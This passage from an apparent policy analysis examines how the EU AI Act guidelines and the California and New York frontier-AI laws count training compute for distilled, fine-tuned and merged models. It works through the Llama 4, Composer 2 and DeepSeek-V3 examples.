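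There are good reasons to count these passes as well. The probabilities are training targets produced by a model, which makes them synthetic data in a fairly natural sense. Even if they aren't synthetic data, the Commission's general rule covers all compute that contributes to capabilities, and its exemptions don't include running a parent model. Lambert and Luccioni also found that the two forms used nearly the same energy, so it would be odd to treat them differently.

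The teacher's probabilities are not public just because the text is, which weakens the argument that a provider could use the exemption for publicly accessible synthetic data. Publishing the probabilities might satisfy the wording of the exemption, but the Commission's reason for it would not apply, because nobody could mistake a table of probabilities for an ordinary web page. At 100 probabilities per token and six bytes for each, the table for 2 trillion tokens would also take up 1.2 petabytes.

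The teacher's forward passes are also hard to classify for the lower threshold, which applies to direct training compute. Counting them moves the 8-billion-parameter student from slightly below 10^23 FLOP to well above it. A teacher that runs inside each training step contributes fairly directly to the update. The case for counting it is weaker if the developer saved its probabilities months earlier, although the student learns the same thing. The Commission wanted this threshold to be simple to check, which favours leaving the teacher out in both cases.

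### Whether the student is a new model

Elsewhere in the guidelines, the Commission mentions distillation when explaining what counts as a single model. It notes that distillation, quantisation (storing weights at lower precision) and merging weights make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. It therefore treats a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run, and counts any development by the same provider "downstream of this large pre-training run" as part of the same model.

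This could matter more than the exclusion. Suppose a provider trains a dense 400-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens and then distils it into a 30-billion-parameter student on 500 billion tokens.

Training the teacher: 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

Training the student: 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^11) = 9.0 × 10^22 FLOP

Running the teacher: 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^11) = 4.0 × 10^23 FLOP

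If the student is a new model, its cumulative total is 4.9 × 10^23 FLOP, far below the systemic-risk threshold. If it is a later stage of the teacher, it is part of a model that is already over the threshold, and the provider's systemic-risk duties cover it. In that case, the provider would not have to add the teacher's compute, because the student would share the teacher's classification.

The Commission does not explain how the two passages fit together. The best test is probably whether the student had a large pre-training run of its own, which the Commission describes as the foundational run that builds a model's general capabilities from a large amount of data. A student that starts from random weights and trains on trillions of tokens has had such a run, so it begins a new lifecycle and the exclusion keeps the teacher's training out of its total. A student that the provider makes by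 cutting layers out of a finished model, then briefly distilling to restore lost performance, looks like later development of the same model. The 30-billion-parameter student falls between these two cases.

The law firm DLA Piper took a stricter view on its blog Technology's Legal Edge. It advised that if a model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, that compute must be taken into account for its distilled and quantised versions, so a small version of a general-purpose model would also be general-purpose.

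That is right for quantised versions, which keep the original's weights in a more compact form. For distillation, it conflicts with the exclusion if the firm means that the provider should add the teacher's compute to the student's. The result may still be right when a provider distils its own model, because the lifecycle passage can make the student part of a model for which the provider already has duties. It doesn't hold when a company distils another provider's model into new weights of its own, because the lifecycle passage covers only work by or for the original provider, and the exclusion has no exception for large parent models.

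### Llama 4 and Behemoth

Meta announced three Llama 4 models in April 2025. Scout and Maverick each use 17 billion parameters per token, while their teacher, Behemoth, uses 288 billion and was still in training at the time. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) says that the training mixture contained more than 30 trillion tokens and that distillation from Behemoth substantially improved Maverick's quality. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of Meta's disclosures, reports that Maverick was trained on about 22 trillion tokens.

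Training Behemoth: 6 × (2.88 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP

Training Maverick: 6 × (1.7 × 10^10) × (2.2 × 10^13) = 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

Running Behemoth over Maverick's text: 2 × (2.88 × 10^11) × (2.2 × 10^13) = 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

Maverick's own training used well under the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If Behemoth supplied probabilities for all of Maverick's training text, running Behemoth took more compute than the threshold by itself.

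Meta reduced this compute through codistillation, in which the student learns while the teacher is still training. Behemoth's own training already required a forward pass over each piece of text, so Meta could reuse the resulting probabilities to train Maverick. According to Meta, these probabilities covered most of Maverick's training data, and the company ran Behemoth separately only for data it added later. The separate passes therefore covered less than half of the text and took less than 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

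| Compute counted | Maverick's total, FLOP |
| --- | --- |
| Its own training | 2.2 × 10^24 |
| Also the separate Behemoth passes | At most 8.6 × 10^24 |
| Also the passes shared with Behemoth's training | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Also the rest of Behemoth's training | 5.4 × 10^25 to 6.0 × 10^25 |

Maverick is over the threshold only if the shared passes count. The Commission's general rule seems to cover them because they contributed to Maverick's capabilities. But they are also part of the compute used to train a parent model, which the Commission excludes. The exclusion probably takes precedence because it is more specific, and because Meta would have run those passes even if Maverick had never existed.

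If Meta had finished Behemoth first and then run it over the same 22 trillion tokens, all of those passes would probably have counted, and Maverick would have exceeded the threshold. This is a strange result, because the student could have learned from equally good probabilities either way. Codistillation does use less compute overall, but the saving doesn't make the student less capable.

An outsider couldn't have worked this out from Meta's published figures. The survey reports 2.38 million H100-hours for pre-training Maverick. Running Behemoth over all of Maverick's training text would have taken about 9 million H100-hours at the speed Meta gave for Behemoth's pre-training, so the published figure can't include all of those passes.

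Llama 4 came out before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, so Meta has until August 2027 to comply for these models. It may never need to comply for Behemoth. Lockwood writes in *llama 4*, a page on a personal website, that Meta abandoned Behemoth before release because it performed poorly. The EU's duties fall on companies that place a model on the market, so a company may have no duties for a teacher it uses only internally, and the exclusion keeps the teacher's training compute out of the students' totals.

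### Arguments for and against counting the teacher's training

Epoch AI argues that the teacher's compute largely determines what the student can learn, and that current policies usually ignore this compute. Its example is DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Comparing only the two training runs would suggest that DistilBERT was far weaker than its teacher.

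The scaling experiments partly support this. When the teacher's compute is not counted, a student trained on a modest number of tokens performs better than expected from its own compute. But the advantage disappears if training continues long enough, so counting only the student's compute is most misleading for short runs. Meta's account of Maverick suggests that distillation can still help over trillions of tokens, although Meta published no comparison with an undistilled version.

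The most common objection to counting the teacher's training is that the same compute would be counted more than once. If Scout and Maverick each included all of Behemoth's training, their totals would add up to more than 10^26 FLOP, although Behemoth accounts for only 5.2 × 10^25. As with a shared synthetic dataset, double counting would distort an industry-wide total but matters much less for a threshold that regulators apply to each model separately.

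A stronger objection is that the teacher's training compute is a poor measure of what the student received from it. Suppose a developer distils Behemoth into a 1-billion-parameter model using 100 billion tokens. Training the student takes 6 × 10^20 FLOP, but counting the teacher in full would bring the student's total to 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than five times the EU's higher threshold. Such a small model could not come close to the most advanced ones. And because of the capacity gap, a developer could use more compute to train the teacher and get a worse student with a higher total.

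The compute used to run the teacher is more informative, because it grows with both the teacher's size and the amount of text the student learns from. It is 5.8 × 10^22 FLOP for the 1-billion-parameter student and would be 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP for Maverick. This is a reasonable argument for the EU's approach of counting the teacher's forward passes but not its training, although the Commission doesn't make it. Codistillation is the main case in which the approach fails.

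Counting the teacher's training compute would also be difficult when another company owns the teacher. The student's developer can estimate the compute used to run the teacher from the number of tokens it bought, but has no similar way to estimate the compute used to train the teacher. A cap or a default value would help, though any default would be wrong for many teachers.

### New York's distillation clause

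New York's legislators tried to cover student models without adding the teacher's compute to the student's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, classified a model as a frontier model if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. A model made by "applying knowledge distillation" to such a model also counted if its own compute cost more than $5 million.

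The act defined knowledge distillation as training a smaller model with a larger one or with "the output" of a larger one, so the definition included both forms. The smaller model also had to have capabilities similar or equivalent to the larger one's. This requirement would have excluded the 1-billion-parameter student in the example above, but the act did not specify how similar the capabilities had to be.

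Compute cost meant only the cost of the final training run at average cloud prices. At $2 per GPU-hour, the $5 million threshold buys 2.5 million hours, slightly more than Meta used to pre-train Maverick. At that price, a student with the same training run would have fallen just outside the clause, even with a teacher above 10^26 operations. The clause would not have covered Maverick at any price, because the estimated training compute of its teacher, Behemoth, was only about half of 10^26 operations. The clause also applied only to direct students of a model above 10^26 operations, so a student's own student could fall outside it.

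A company that only distilled other companies' models would often also have been exempt from the act's duties, because they applied only to large developers, which had to have spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. The clause mainly mattered for companies that trained a very large model and then released smaller versions of it.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amendments replaced the distillation clause and the cost thresholds with a definition taken almost word for word from California's SB 53. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027 and does not mention teacher models.

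New York will therefore have the same gap as California, but the argument against counting the teacher's compute is somewhat stronger there because legislators removed a clause on distillation. The removal is limited evidence, since the old clause classified student models by the teacher they were distilled from and never added the teacher's compute to theirs, and legislators replaced most of the act at once to match California. New York's regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, has broad power to make rules under the act, so it might be able to clarify the definition without new legislation.

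Both states can still regulate a large teacher directly, even if its developer never releases it. Cooley notes that large frontier developers must send regulators summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using frontier models internally. A company that trained a teacher with more than 10^26 operations and used it only to produce students would have to assess the teacher's risks, whatever training compute it reported for the students.

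## Base checkpoints and earlier models

A model can learn from a teacher model's output, and it can also start from an earlier model's weights. In the EU, a provider counts the compute used to train those weights but not the compute used to train the teacher.

### How a new model takes over old weights

The simplest way to reuse an earlier model is to load a saved checkpoint and keep training it. Continued pre-training does this with a large amount of text, often from one field such as programming, and can take more compute than the original run. Fine-tuning uses a smaller set of chosen examples. Both use the same amount of compute per token as pre-training, and there is no exact boundary between them.

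Merging combines several sets of weights. For example, a developer might fine-tune one base model on law and a second copy of it on medicine, then average the two values of each parameter:

w = (w₁ + w₂) / 2.

For a 70-billion-parameter model, this takes about 1.4 × 10^11 operations, which is negligible. Developers also average checkpoints saved at different points in a single run.

A developer can also grow a small trained model into a larger one by copying its weights into part of the larger model and filling in the rest, for instance with duplicates of existing layers. The developer then trains the whole model, which normally learns faster than one that starts from random weights.

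In all these cases, the new model benefits from training done before its own began. Before its first update, a model that starts from a checkpoint already predicts text as well as the old model did, and the benefit can last through later stages. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools, describes an experiment in which researchers gave a small open model three different amounts of continued pre-training on code, then put each version through the same reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better before reinforcement learning reached higher rewards. Three versions of one model are limited evidence, but the result supports counting the compute behind a checkpoint.

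### The EU rule for inherited weights

When a provider combines existing weights or starts from them, the European Commission requires it to add the compute used to train those weights to the new model's cumulative total. Suppose a provider trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, using 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the model serves only as a teacher, none of that compute counts toward the student's total. If the provider instead continues training the same weights on another 9 trillion tokens, it uses another 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and has to report a total of 1.01 × 10^25, which is over the systemic-risk threshold.

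Merging creates a risk of counting the same training twice. Suppose a base model took 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and the provider fine-tunes two copies with 5 × 10^23 each before averaging them. Adding the full totals of the two copies gives 1.3 × 10^25. But the provider trained the base only once, so the correct figure is

6.0 × 10^24 + 2 × (5 × 10^23) = 7.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

The guidelines don't explicitly rule out the larger figure, but the figure to report is the compute "used to train the combined model weights", and the chips performed those operations once.

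The rule is harder to apply when a new model keeps only some of the old weights. If a provider removes half the layers of the 70-billion-parameter model, the remaining 35 billion parameters account for about half of its training compute, or 3.15 × 10^24 FLOP. But the removed layers helped determine the final values of those parameters during training. Counting all 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP is the safer choice for the provider, though the guidelines could support either figure.

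The AI Office's April 2025 draft had a similar rule, but gave mixture-of-experts models as an example of combining smaller models. The Commission replaced that example with merging and averaging. The correction was sensible because developers usually train all the experts together as one model.

When a single provider develops its model further, the earlier compute stays in the total because the later work belongs to the same model's lifecycle, so it rarely matters whether the result is a new model. Under the draft guidelines, a provider's own modification could create a distinct model if it used more than about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, or 3 × 10^24 FLOP for the systemic-risk duties. The final guidelines have no such thresholds.

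### When another company trained the original

Many companies start from weights that someone else has published. The Commission calls these companies downstream modifiers. A modifier becomes the provider of the modified model, with its own duties, only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

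If the modifier trains the same weights without changing the model's size, the parameters cancel out:

6 × P × D(modification) > (6 × P × D(original)) / 3

D(modification) > D(original) / 3

A company that modifies a model trained on 15 trillion tokens becomes a provider if it trains it on more than 5 trillion additional tokens, whatever the model's size. The Commission chose a relative test because a fixed number of operations would allow much less further training on a large model than on a small one.

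A modifier that doesn't know and can't estimate the original model's compute uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it does not.

| Original model | Limit if its compute is known | Limit if its compute is unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General-purpose, 6 × 10^23 FLOP | 2 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
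| General-purpose, 9 × 10^24 FLOP | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| Systemic risk, 6 × 10^25 FLOP | 2 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

The fallback is normally stricter, because the original model's training compute is usually above the threshold the Commission uses to calculate the fallback. In the second row, the fallback is about 90 times stricter. Modifiers therefore have a good reason to estimate the original's compute. They can often do this for open models, since they know the number of parameters and may be able to find the number of training tokens.

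If the original model has no systemic risk, a modifier that passes the test needs to cover only the modification in its technical documentation, copyright policy and summary of training content. If the original has systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to have it too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full set of risk duties. The Commission reasons that the original provider could not have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risk.

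The Commission expected few modifications to pass the test at first. It also left open who counts as the modifier when a customer fine-tunes a model through the original provider's API. Control over the weights may be an important factor.

### The sum that the Commission dropped

The AI Office's April draft used fixed limits. A modifier took on the basic duties if its modification used more than about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. If the original model already had systemic risk, the modifier also took on the systemic-risk duties above about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the original did not, the modifier became a systemic-risk provider when its own compute and the original's together exceeded 10^25 FLOP, provided it knew the original figure or could reasonably be expected to know it. The AI Office reasoned that nobody would otherwise have assessed the modified model's risks, since the original had been below the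 threshold.

In *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, Microsoft objected to adding the original model's compute to the modifier's. It argued that if the original was just below 10^25 FLOP, a small company could become a systemic-risk provider through a tiny modification that hardly changed the risk. It added that a modifier near the threshold might avoid making minor safety improvements. Modifiers also might not know the original's compute, Microsoft said, because providers would have to disclose it to regulators but not to downstream companies.

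The last point was the weakest, because the draft applied the sum only to modifiers that knew the figure or should have known it. The objection about tiny modifications was stronger, because a company that added 10^22 FLOP to a model trained with 9.995 × 10^24 FLOP would have had to assess the systemic risks of a model that was almost entirely someone else's work.

The final guidelines contain the one-third test but not the sum, and they don't cover modifications that first take a model over 10^25 FLOP. For example, company A might publish a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and company B might continue training it.

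If B uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP, it passes the one-third test and becomes a provider. Under the rule on inherited weights, its model's training compute is 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so Article 51(2) should apply. B could reply that the Commission's section on modifiers with systemic risk covers only cases where the original model already had systemic risk. This argument is not very strong because the guidelines cannot narrow the act and, according to a footnote, passing the 10^25 threshold is a separate reason to notify.

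If B uses only 2 × 10^24 FLOP, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, but B has used less than a third of A's compute. Under the indicative test B is not a provider, and A's own model is still below the threshold, so neither company seems to have systemic-risk duties. This can happen whenever training the original model took between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The Commission could still argue that B changed the model's systemic risk significantly, but it would need evidence about what the model can do.

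A chain of modifiers could produce a larger gap. If each company compares its work with the model it received, three successive modifications of just under a third would multiply the original compute by about

(4/3)³ ≈ 2.4

without making any of the companies a provider. Comparing each modification with the first model in the chain would produce a smaller increase, but it still would not combine the work of different companies. The guidelines also don't clearly say whether one company should add up several modifications of its own.

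### SB 53's "preceding foundation model"

California's definition counts the original training run and later modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The calculation is simple if one company does all the training, but the wording is less clear when one company trains the original model and another modifies it.

Suppose company A trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and company B trains it further with 4 × 10^25. The final model's training compute is 1.2 × 10^26 operations if A's run counts and 4 × 10^25 if it doesn't.

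The wording favours the larger total. The phrase "the developer applies" describes only the modifications, not the original training run, and the law refers to "a preceding foundation model" without requiring it to be the developer's own. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes the total as cumulative compute from initial training and later modifications. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly includes pre-training and the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow it. Neither source limits the total to one company's work, though they don't address this case directly.

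But most of the act's duties apply to frontier developers, defined as those that have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. Like a company that buys synthetic text, B has arguably not used the computing power that produced what it obtained. On that reading, B has used 4 × 10^25 operations and A has used 8 × 10^25, so B's model could be a frontier model even though neither company is a frontier developer.

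California could reply that the definition of a frontier developer refers back to the rule for counting compute, which includes the original run. On this view, B has used all the computing power counted toward its model. This would close the gap, but it goes beyond the ordinary meaning of "used", and a company would become a frontier developer by fine-tuning someone else's frontier model for an hour. California has no equivalent of the EU's one-third test to exclude such cases.

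The question also affects the transparency reports due for substantially modified frontier models. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post, asks "modified by whom?" and notes that the original developer may not know about another company's changes. The more practical reading is that a developer reports only on versions it deploys. Under that reading, nobody has to report on a version modified by a company that is not a frontier developer. New York's amended law will have the same problem.

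SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, dealt more directly with companies that modify models developed by others. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) describes two ways for a model to be covered. A developer could train it with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, or create it by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The final version of the bill also required the fine-tuning to cost more than $10 million. The bill defined both the company that trained the original model and the company that fine-tuned it as developers. A smaller modification produced a "covered model derivative", and the original developer would still have had to take reasonable precautions against harm from it.

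For an original trained with exactly 10^26 operations, 3 × 10^25 is 30%, close to the EU's third. But regulators could not revise the 3 × 10^25 figure before 2027, so for an original trained with 10^27 operations it would have been only 3%. The second route also did not cover fine-tuned versions of models that began below the threshold. B's 4 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning would have been enough, but A's original was not a covered model.

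### The evidence for a 15% mark

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) tried to find how much fine-tuning gives a model new general abilities. They wrote while Executive Order 14110 was still in force, and worried that a developer could train a model to just below 10^26 operations and then do the rest of the training as fine-tuning. But they thought counting every instance of fine-tuning would be undesirable and impractical. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of pre-training compute, and the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models.

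They settled on the smallest improvement that could be distinguished from noise. Using data from DeepMind's 2022 *Chinchilla* study of how models improve with scale, they put the random variation in a model's prediction error at about 1%. To be 95% confident that a model had improved, they wanted the error to fall by about 2%. In the scaling law they used, error is proportional to C^(−0.15), where C is training compute. The necessary increase is therefore

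0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144,

or 14.4% more compute, which they rounded up to 15%. They proposed counting fine-tuning once its total passed that mark.

The calculation gives the threshold a clear basis, but it probably understates the compute needed. The exponent describes only the part of the error that more training can remove. Text also has some randomness that no model can predict. If half the error were of this kind, a 2% fall in the total would be a 4% fall in the removable half, and would take

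0.96^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.31,

or 31% more compute. The *Chinchilla* data also come from ordinary pre-training, whereas fine-tuning concentrates on chosen tasks and can improve them with much less. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves show three families of models whose test scores rose after fine-tuning that used less than 10% of their training compute. They also cite a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1 to 1%. So the 15% mark is better understood as a rough sign of renewed general training than as a point below which fine-tuning is harmless.

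### How much compute reuse can save

Pistillo and Villalobos also estimated how much compute developers can save by reusing earlier models. They covered distillation and two related methods from reinforcement learning. In kickstarting, a trained agent guides a new one, which can surpass it. Reincarnation uses previously trained agents to avoid training a new one from scratch.

They estimated that kickstarting, reincarnation and distillation could each reduce training compute by up to about tenfold. In one kickstarting experiment, the new agent matched one trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps. Studies of reincarnation found savings of 10 to 15 times when the new agent only had to match the old one, but 2 to 5 times when it had to do better. For distillation, they cite Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4 and used about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute.

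A tenfold saving is an upper estimate, and much of the evidence doesn't carry over easily to large language models. The size of a student relative to its teacher also doesn't measure the saving, because the student may be less capable. Their most relevant figure comes from a direct comparison of language models, in which the best distilled models matched undistilled ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving.

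In one set of experiments, growing a small model into a larger one reduced training compute by between 20 and 76%, with the largest reduction for an image model. In another experiment, grown models reached the same performance with about half the usual compute, and training the small model took only 1% of the total.

They recommended lowering the thresholds to match. The EU threshold would fall to 10^24 FLOP for distilled and other reused models, and to 5 × 10^24 or even 2 × 10^24 FLOP for grown models. The tenfold reduction would treat every reused model as if it had achieved the full saving in their upper estimate. They also proposed regulating any student model whose teacher model was above the threshold, even if the developer kept the teacher secret.

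The EU guidelines, published later in 2025, settled some of these points. Pistillo and Villalobos had found it unclear whether the AI Act counts all fine-tuning or only fine-tuning above some minimum. The Commission counts all fine-tuning by the original provider and applies the one-third test to fine-tuning by another company. Its rule on inherited weights also confirmed that the total for a model grown from a smaller one includes the smaller model's compute.

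The Commission did not adjust for the compute saved by growing a large model from a smaller one. If training the small model took 1% of the total, counting it hardly changes the figure, even if the grown model needed only half the usual compute. For distillation, the Commission excluded the teacher's training, despite a recommendation to count it. The provider of a model built using an earlier one therefore has no systemic-risk duties if the counted compute stays below 10^25 FLOP, unless the Commission designates the model.

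### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

In March 2026 Cursor released Composer 2, a programming model based on Kimi K2.5. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K2.5 as an open-weight model with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which it uses 32 billion per token. Cursor continued pre-training it on a large dataset that was mostly code, then fine-tuned it briefly and put it through large-scale reinforcement learning on programming tasks.

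Cursor did not mention Kimi when it announced the model. After outsiders noticed the connection, co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss", according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot confirmed that Kimi K2.5 was the model's foundation and described Cursor's access as part of an authorised commercial partnership.

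Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice-president of developer education, then said the base model accounted for roughly a quarter of Composer 2's total compute, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). The Decoder instead reports that the base model accounted for a quarter of the pre-training. In either case, Cursor used at least three times as much compute as Moonshot, which is at least nine times the EU's limit for modifiers.

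Robinson's figure may include a lot of compute that doesn't count. When the original model has no systemic risk, the one-third test uses direct training compute, which may exclude the generation of attempts in reinforcement learning. Cursor would still reach the limit if only a ninth of its compute counted, so it is very probably the provider of Composer 2 in the EU, assuming that the model is general-purpose. Composer 2 specialises in programming, but the Commission treats code as text, and the model inherits the general abilities of its base model.

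Two months later, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* presented a new version built on the same Kimi checkpoint. According to the newsletter *Model Drop* (2026), Cursor's share of the new version's total compute is 85%.

| | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model's share of total compute | About 25% | About 15% |
| Cursor's compute relative to the base's | 3 times | 5.7 times |
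| Base compute that would put the total at 10^25 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^24 |
| Base training tokens needed to reach that figure | 13 trillion | 7.8 trillion |

The last row divides the base's compute by 6 × (32 × 10^9), the training compute per token. Neither token count is large by recent standards, since two of the small models in the Commission's examples were trained on 36 trillion tokens. Both versions of Composer could therefore be over the systemic-risk threshold, although Kimi K2.5 would need about 52 trillion tokens to pass it on its own. Cursor trained partly in 8-bit and 4-bit number formats, which are faster to compute with, but this doesn't lower the total because the Commission counts operations equally at any precision.

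If Kimi K2.5 is below the threshold and Composer 2 is above it, the final guidelines don't address Cursor's situation. Under the April draft, Cursor would have had to add Moonshot's compute to its own if it knew Moonshot's figure or could reasonably be expected to know it. Under the final text, Cursor should probably reach the same total through the rule on inherited weights, because it has passed the one-third test, but it could raise the same objection as company B.

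The base contributed a good deal to the finished model. In Cursor's tests, Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1 on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public programming benchmark, and Composer 2 scored 73.7. On Cursor's internal benchmark, based on its engineers' real work, the score rose from 36.0 to 61.3. Counting only Cursor's compute would leave out the training behind much of the SWE-bench score, and counting only Moonshot's would leave out the training behind most of the gain on the internal benchmark.

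In California, whose original run counts probably makes no difference for Composer 2, because the model would reach 10^26 operations only if Moonshot had trained the base on about 130 trillion tokens. SB 1047's fine-tuning clause would not have covered Composer 2 either, because it applied only if training the base model, Kimi K2.5, had itself taken more than 10^26 operations.

Composer 2.5 also learned from a version of itself. When the model made a mistake, Cursor inserted a hint into the text and trained the model to give the same probabilities without the hint as it had given with it. The teacher and student shared weights, so this is an example of a parent model that "coincides with the concerned model". Cursor should count the training of those weights once, and the extra forward passes with the hint also seem to count toward the cumulative total.

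Cursor is training its next model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. If that means ten times as much as Composer 2.5, and Composer 2.5 took more than 10^25 FLOP, the new model will pass California's threshold without any compute inherited from an earlier model.

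## Proposed counting standards and whether a wider count is better

There is no standard method of counting upstream compute outside the law either. An industry association, a research institute and several groups of researchers have each used or proposed a different method. They disagree mainly about whether a model's total should include all the compute that contributed to its capabilities or only the training compute that is easy to measure.

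### An industry standard and a research convention

In 2024 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, published a short standard for measuring training compute, an *Issue Brief* that it appears not to have replaced. The Forum recommends counting every operation equally regardless of number format, leaving out recomputed activations, and accepting approximations that change the total by less than 5%. The European Commission later took the same position on number formats and recomputation in its guidelines.

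The Forum also leaves out versions and branches of a model that the developer discards, because information from them "is not explicitly included in the final model". If a developer trains several models separately, combines them and then trains the combination further, the Forum treats it as one model and counts all the computation. The Forum counts a chat model and a safety filter as two models if they were never trained together, even when customers always use them as one product.

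The brief does not mention synthetic data or distillation, and its principles give no clear answer on whether to count them. Generated text becomes part of the training data, so the compute used to produce it seems more like part of the model's total than compute spent on a discarded branch does. But the generator and the new model never train together as one system, which suggests counting them as two models with separate totals. The same applies to a teacher and its student.

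Epoch AI, whose database of training compute many researchers use, has a simpler convention. It adds pre-training and post-training compute without weighting either, and excludes "ancillary" uses such as generating synthetic data. It also counts the compute used to train the checkpoint a model starts from. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, which must include pre-training the older model that R1 started from. The convention suits outsiders, who can often find a model's parameter and token counts but rarely learn how its developer made the data.

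### Counting the whole project

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) worry that developers will exploit whatever a standard leaves out. They would count all the compute a project uses to develop a model, including the compute used to train its teacher models. They exempt freely available resources, unless the same developer released them recently.

That exception would close a gap in the EU guidelines, under which a developer can publish its own synthetic corpus and stop counting the compute that generated it. Regulators would still have to define "recent", and a developer that plans far enough ahead could publish a dataset and wait until it no longer meets that definition.

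The exemption fits poorly with the idea that a compute total should reflect capability. Cursor built Composer 2 on the open weights of Kimi K2.5. The EU guidelines count the compute used to produce such weights, while Casper, Bailey and Schreier would apparently leave it out, although the weights are equally useful whoever paid to train them. Their rule makes more sense as a measure of what one developer added to resources everyone already had.

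### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million covered

One of their examples is DeepSeek-V3, which reportedly cost less than $6 million to train. They use it to argue that a figure for training alone can greatly understate what a model took to develop. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) breaks down the training cost, assuming each H800 chip rents for $2 an hour.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
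| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek wrote that its cost figure covers only the "official training" and excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, in which researchers change one part of a design to see what it contributes. Casper, Bailey and Schreier are therefore right that the figure is not the cost of the whole project, but DeepSeek never presented it that way.

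For the training it does cover, the figure is plausible. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pre-training took about

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP with a separate cost model and predicts about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the number DeepSeek reported.

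The teacher model is a less obvious omission. During post-training, DeepSeek distilled reasoning ability into V3 from one of its R1 models, which learn through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek doesn't list this teacher among its exclusions, but training it could hardly have taken only 5,000 GPU-hours.

The settings in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) allow a rough check. R1-Zero, one model in the series, trained for 10,400 steps on 512 answers each, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer that later rose to 65,536. If every answer had reached the limit, the model would have written about 2.1 × 10^11 tokens. Each token needs a forward pass to generate it, another through a reference copy of the model, and a training pass, or about 10 FLOP per active parameter:

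10 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (2.1 × 10^11) ≈ 7.8 × 10^22 FLOP.

That is 2.4% of V3's pre-training, far below the one-fifth that Epoch AI estimated for the same model. The formula leaves out operations that grow with the length of the text. These matter for answers this long, but typical answers were well short of the limit. Even at an average of 5,000 tokens, the reinforcement learning would have taken about 8,000 GPU-hours at V3's pre-training efficiency. If V3's teacher trained in a similar way, the published cost very probably leaves out that training.

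Including the teacher's compute can also lead to double counting. R1 started from V3's own pre-trained weights. If the teacher did too, adding the teacher's full total to V3's would count V3's pre-training twice and give about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting each operation once gives at most about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

The excluded research could matter much more. V3 would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP under a project-wide count if DeepSeek's other work on it took just over twice as much compute as pre-training. That is quite possible, since Epoch AI reports that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two other Chinese developers, use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. But DeepSeek has presumably used the same research for later models, and a project-wide count needs a rule for where one project ends and the next begins.

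### Which Commission text supported counting teachers

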